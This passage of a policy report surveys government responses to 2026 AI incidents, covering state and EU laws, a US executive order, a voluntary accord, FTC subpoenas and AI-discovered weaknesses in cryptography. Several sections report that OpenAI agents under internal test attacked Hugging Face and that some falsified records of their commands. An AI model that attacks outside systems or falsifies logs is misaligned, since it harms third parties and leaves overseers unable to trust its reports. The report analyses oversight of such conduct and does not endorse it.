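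Investors may make voluntary pauses less likely. In August, Heath thought the stock market would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been listed when it paused its largest training run. Anthropic has been listed since 19 November, so its managers will have to explain any long pause to shareholders as well as staff.

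## How governments have responded

As of December 2026, governments had responded to that year's attacks mostly with voluntary agreements, investigations and proposals. California, New York and the European Union had laws on frontier models, but all three had passed them before the attacks. A law can bind every developer that does business in a country, whereas a company can end a voluntary pause at any time and its rivals can ignore the pause.

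### Laws from before the attacks

The EU's AI Act began in 2021 as a bill about particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators added duties for developers of the general-purpose models behind such products. California's governor vetoed a strict bill on frontier models in 2024, asked a panel of experts for advice, and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

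All three laws are binding. They require developers of the largest models to plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
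| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same companies | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, EU | Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

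The attack on Hugging Face exposes a weakness in California's SB 53, which requires developers to report four kinds of incident. Three involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's agents injured nobody, and although some falsified records of their commands, a lawyer could argue that this didn't raise the risk of catastrophe. The law might therefore not require developers to report near misses, which are the most useful incidents to learn from.

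The EU's code of practice fits the case better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. But the European Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026, about two weeks after the attack ended. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the market, but OpenAI never meant to release the internal model that led the attack.

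Meanwhile, the federal government was trying to weaken state AI laws. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes a December 2025 order that set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and made some federal funding conditional on a state having no "onerous" ones. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override certain state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's law remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

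### The June executive order

Claude Mythos Preview changed federal policy more than any attack did in the first half of 2026. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic's announcement of the model in April prompted the Trump administration to speed up its existing work on AI and cybersecurity. Officials wanted federal agencies to use the model to look for flaws in their own networks.

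Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that President Trump put off signing an executive order on AI in May because of concerns about regulation. He signed a softer version on 2 June. Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked developers for 90 days of access to a new model before its release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final order reduced this to up to 30 days.

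The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the National Security Agency to measure a model's hacking skill with a classified test, and the agency's director decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as operators of essential services, receive the model. The order also creates a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

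The order binds federal agencies but not developers, and it expressly bars using this process to create a compulsory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested money for it.

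The administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. That was a stronger step than anything in the order, and it shows that an administration opposed to licensing may still stop a particular model. Newton describes US policy as swinging between de facto licensing and public encouragement to go faster.

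Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and kept it private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the 30-day review, developers would limit their own employees' access to a model and log who used it. These controls would help with risks inside the company only shortly before release, because officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The models that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI, so a review just before release would probably have come too late to prevent the attack.

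The framework appeared two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in that attack, but the June order had already set a deadline of 1 August for it, so the attack didn't cause it. The thresholds and the list of trusted partners are secret (Fortune, 2026), so smaller developers can't tell whether the framework applies to them, and outsiders can't check whether officials changed it in response to the attack.

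### The September accord

The agreement that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September is much more clearly linked to the attacks. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball attributes the concern behind it partly to AI cybersecurity incidents and partly to developers' own calls to slow down. There was also political pressure, with congressional elections five weeks away. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

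Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also promised to have independent auditors check whether the models work as intended and a board committee review the results. The White House announced no penalty for breaking these promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

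Five days later Trump created a task force to lead federal AI policy, headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). He had already told agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", and he named the group the Super Intelligence Force. The new wording makes the rules harder to discuss, because officials no longer have a separate word for systems far beyond human ability.

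The original accord had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the task force and the companies agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December each company should form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold the first board review by then.

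The accord's deadlines make it easy to check whether a company has kept its promise, but they mostly cover appointments and plans. The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and still comply if the auditor produced no findings for a year. The companies have not said publicly whether the auditors will have the access and powers that embedded evaluators would need.

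### Subpoenas, lawsuits and a proposed ban

In mid-October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported that the subpoenas concerned safety incidents and that the agency also wanted documents on safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies.

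The FTC could start without a new law because it is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. The same power might make the accord partly enforceable. If a company publicly promises to hire an auditor and doesn't, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. It is unclear whether the FTC would do so, because its chairman also helps lead the task force that is working with these companies on the accord.

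Private lawsuits could matter as much. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. If a court agrees, developers will have a financial reason to contain their agents even where no safety rule applies. But court cases take years, and a company can't pay more in compensation than it is worth, however large the catastrophe.

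In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI. It is the only measure described here that would cap AI capability by law. The bill is hard to attribute to the summer's attacks, since Sanders had already called for a halt to new data centres in December 2025.

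The bill has not become law, and its definition of precursors is a serious problem. The magazine Reason argued that the bill would outlaw some current AI systems. But a narrow definition could miss a system that becomes dangerous before it shows any listed trait. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would address the process most likely to raise capability quickly, but inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden research from the ordinary programming that AI already does at every leading company.

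### Alerts and declarations abroad

On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, issued a joint warning in response to the pace of AI development and the possibility that hostile states would catch up. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes their view that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". The warning had no legal force. It came a month before anyone outside the companies knew about the attack on Hugging Face, but it was about attackers using AI, and no human attacker directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

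Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China signed. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Shared alerts could have helped in July, when Hugging Face spent days investigating an attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, though this doesn't establish that the attack led to the promise.

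Two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The request is not binding, and his term ends on 31 December, so a successor will have to pursue it. Governments took 13 years to get from the first scientific warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol. A year is enough for them to agree on a declaration, and perhaps on a duty to report incidents if they start from existing rules.

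China's binding rules also predate the 2026 attacks. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules that are largely about content, including security assessments for services that could influence public opinion. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. In October 2023 the government's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control, and in July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. These stated positions don't show how strictly the government would limit a Chinese company close to overtaking its American rivals.

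Some Chinese commentators read American safety policy as an attempt to gain power. In *美发布新版人工智能行政令*, a signed commentary in a Chinese military newspaper, 王 (2026) argued that the June order's tests could become a hard entry requirement and that its trusted partners would form a small club under American standards. The commentary is not an official statement, but it suggests how difficult it would be for the United States to persuade China to accept a common test, particularly a classified one run by the NSA.

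### Weaknesses in cryptography

In most of these cases, governments reacted to attacks or to models that could carry them out. In cryptography, they had a chance to act on AI discoveries before anyone was known to have used those discoveries to do harm.

On 28 July Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

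Anthropic said the attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Strength is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength cuts the work by far more than half. If a method's strength fell from 128 bits to 64, the work would fall from about 3 × 10³⁸ steps to about 2 × 10¹⁹. A machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about ten trillion years at 128 bits and less than 20 seconds at 64.

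HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. They could act that fast because they accepted the result, they had the authority to withdraw their own proposal, and nobody was using it yet.

The results Anthropic published on 30 November concerned cryptographic methods already in use. Lattice cryptography hides a secret in a regular grid of points with hundreds of dimensions, where finding the grid point closest to a given position is hard. To keep the keys small, designers often use grids with extra structure, which an attacker might exploit. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,000, a typical quasi-polynomial running time of n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹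 for 2ⁿ.

Two American standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the new attack breaks neither. It expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant methods. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Three of Anthropic's four papers also contained evidence for the security of some lattice systems.

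Britain's cybersecurity agency said a separate set of unpublished discoveries affected cryptography now in use. Those discoveries led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that the recent discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders can't check that assessment while the findings remain secret. It is consistent with the advice to switch faster, though, because replacing cryptography across the internet takes years.

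The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to restrict further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December, but said they had told the government about the weaknesses and restricted access to the findings, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

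The NSA's reported request to keep a working attack secret and to stop the research should be treated as two separate measures. Secrecy gives engineers time to replace the vulnerable method, but stopping the research leaves the weakness in place and makes it more likely that somebody else finds it first. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar argument, supporting careful disclosure but opposing a slowdown in research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The NSA also breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so a small team working with it would give the agency early knowledge that it could use for either purpose.

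### The case for restraint

In the June order, the White House said it was avoiding compulsory rules because American leadership in AI depends on not stifling innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The vice president made a similar case for working with companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Three practical objections to early rules are stronger than this general one.

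Legislators may target the wrong risk. SB 53's list of incidents focuses on deaths and enormous losses, but the first widely reported loss of control involved neither. Thresholds based on training computation also became less informative once developers made large gains from longer reasoning and better training methods. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in AI had "rendered obsolete" the principles in a report by the House's AI task force.

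Rules can also slow defence. Under the June order's timetable, the government could have a model for 30 days before the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids receive it. If the model can find flaws that nobody else knows about, the delay may be worth it, because officials have time to look for ways people could misuse it. But if attackers already have a comparable model, the delay leaves those operators exposed for a month. Giving trusted defenders access at the same time as the government could avoid this.

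Strict national rules might help a foreign rival. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters quoted a US official who considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, though two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. To the extent that the official is right, this argument against strict rules is weaker, because Chinese developers would have less to copy if American companies released their best models more slowly. It would still be a good argument against an American pause long enough for China to take the lead on its own.

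### Promises under competition

Companies are least likely to keep a voluntary promise when doing so would mean losing their lead. If each of the accord's six signatories had a 90% chance of keeping such a promise, independently of the others, the chance that all six would keep it would be only 53% (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). In practice, the companies watch one another, so one defection would make others more likely. Early in 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause, partly because its competitors would carry on.

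The United States has tried voluntary commitments before. In September 2023 the White House (2023) announced that eight companies had joined the seven that had already made commitments, which included outside testing of models before release. It called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025. More than three years after the first commitments, leading developers again promised outside checks.

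Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The objections to early rules apply more to some measures than to others. A duty to report any loss of control within days, even one that injured nobody, would not slow defenders, and it would reveal little to rivals if the reports stayed confidential. It would also help legislators learn which risks to regulate. The case for waiting is much stronger for detailed technical standards and fixed limits on capability, which Congress could easily get wrong and would find hard to revise.

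### Speed and binding force

| Measure, 2026 | What prompted it | Does it bind AI companies? | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June | Mythos Preview sped up existing work | No | In effect; it led to an unpublished framework |
| Five Eyes alert, June | Faster AI progress and fear of hostile states | No | Issued as advice |
| White House accord, September | Partly the AI cyberattacks of the summer | No | First deadlines on 31 December |
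| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Not tied to one incident | It would | Not passed |
| FTC investigation, confirmed in October | Safety incidents, according to CBS News | Yes, companies must answer subpoenas | Under way |
| Paris Call, November | Not tied to one incident | No | Signed |
| UN request, November | Not tied to one incident | No | Talks still to come |

Governments produced documents quickly. The June order came about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the September accord came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, took more than five years to go from a proposal to enforceable fines on general-purpose models. But the fast measures were voluntary for companies, and the binding ones relied on powers that legislators had granted earlier. Governments responded to Chernobyl and the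 Colonial Pipeline attack in the same way.

Warnings about flaws in software and cryptography led to the most practical work. Government agencies already existed to handle such flaws, the remedy was to repair or replace the flawed systems, and both companies and governments wanted this done. The misaligned behaviour behind the summer's attacks has so far led to an investigation and a promise of auditors.

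Governments have done least about the speed of AI research. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and the company announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. No law or agreement described here requires a developer to slow down when that happens.
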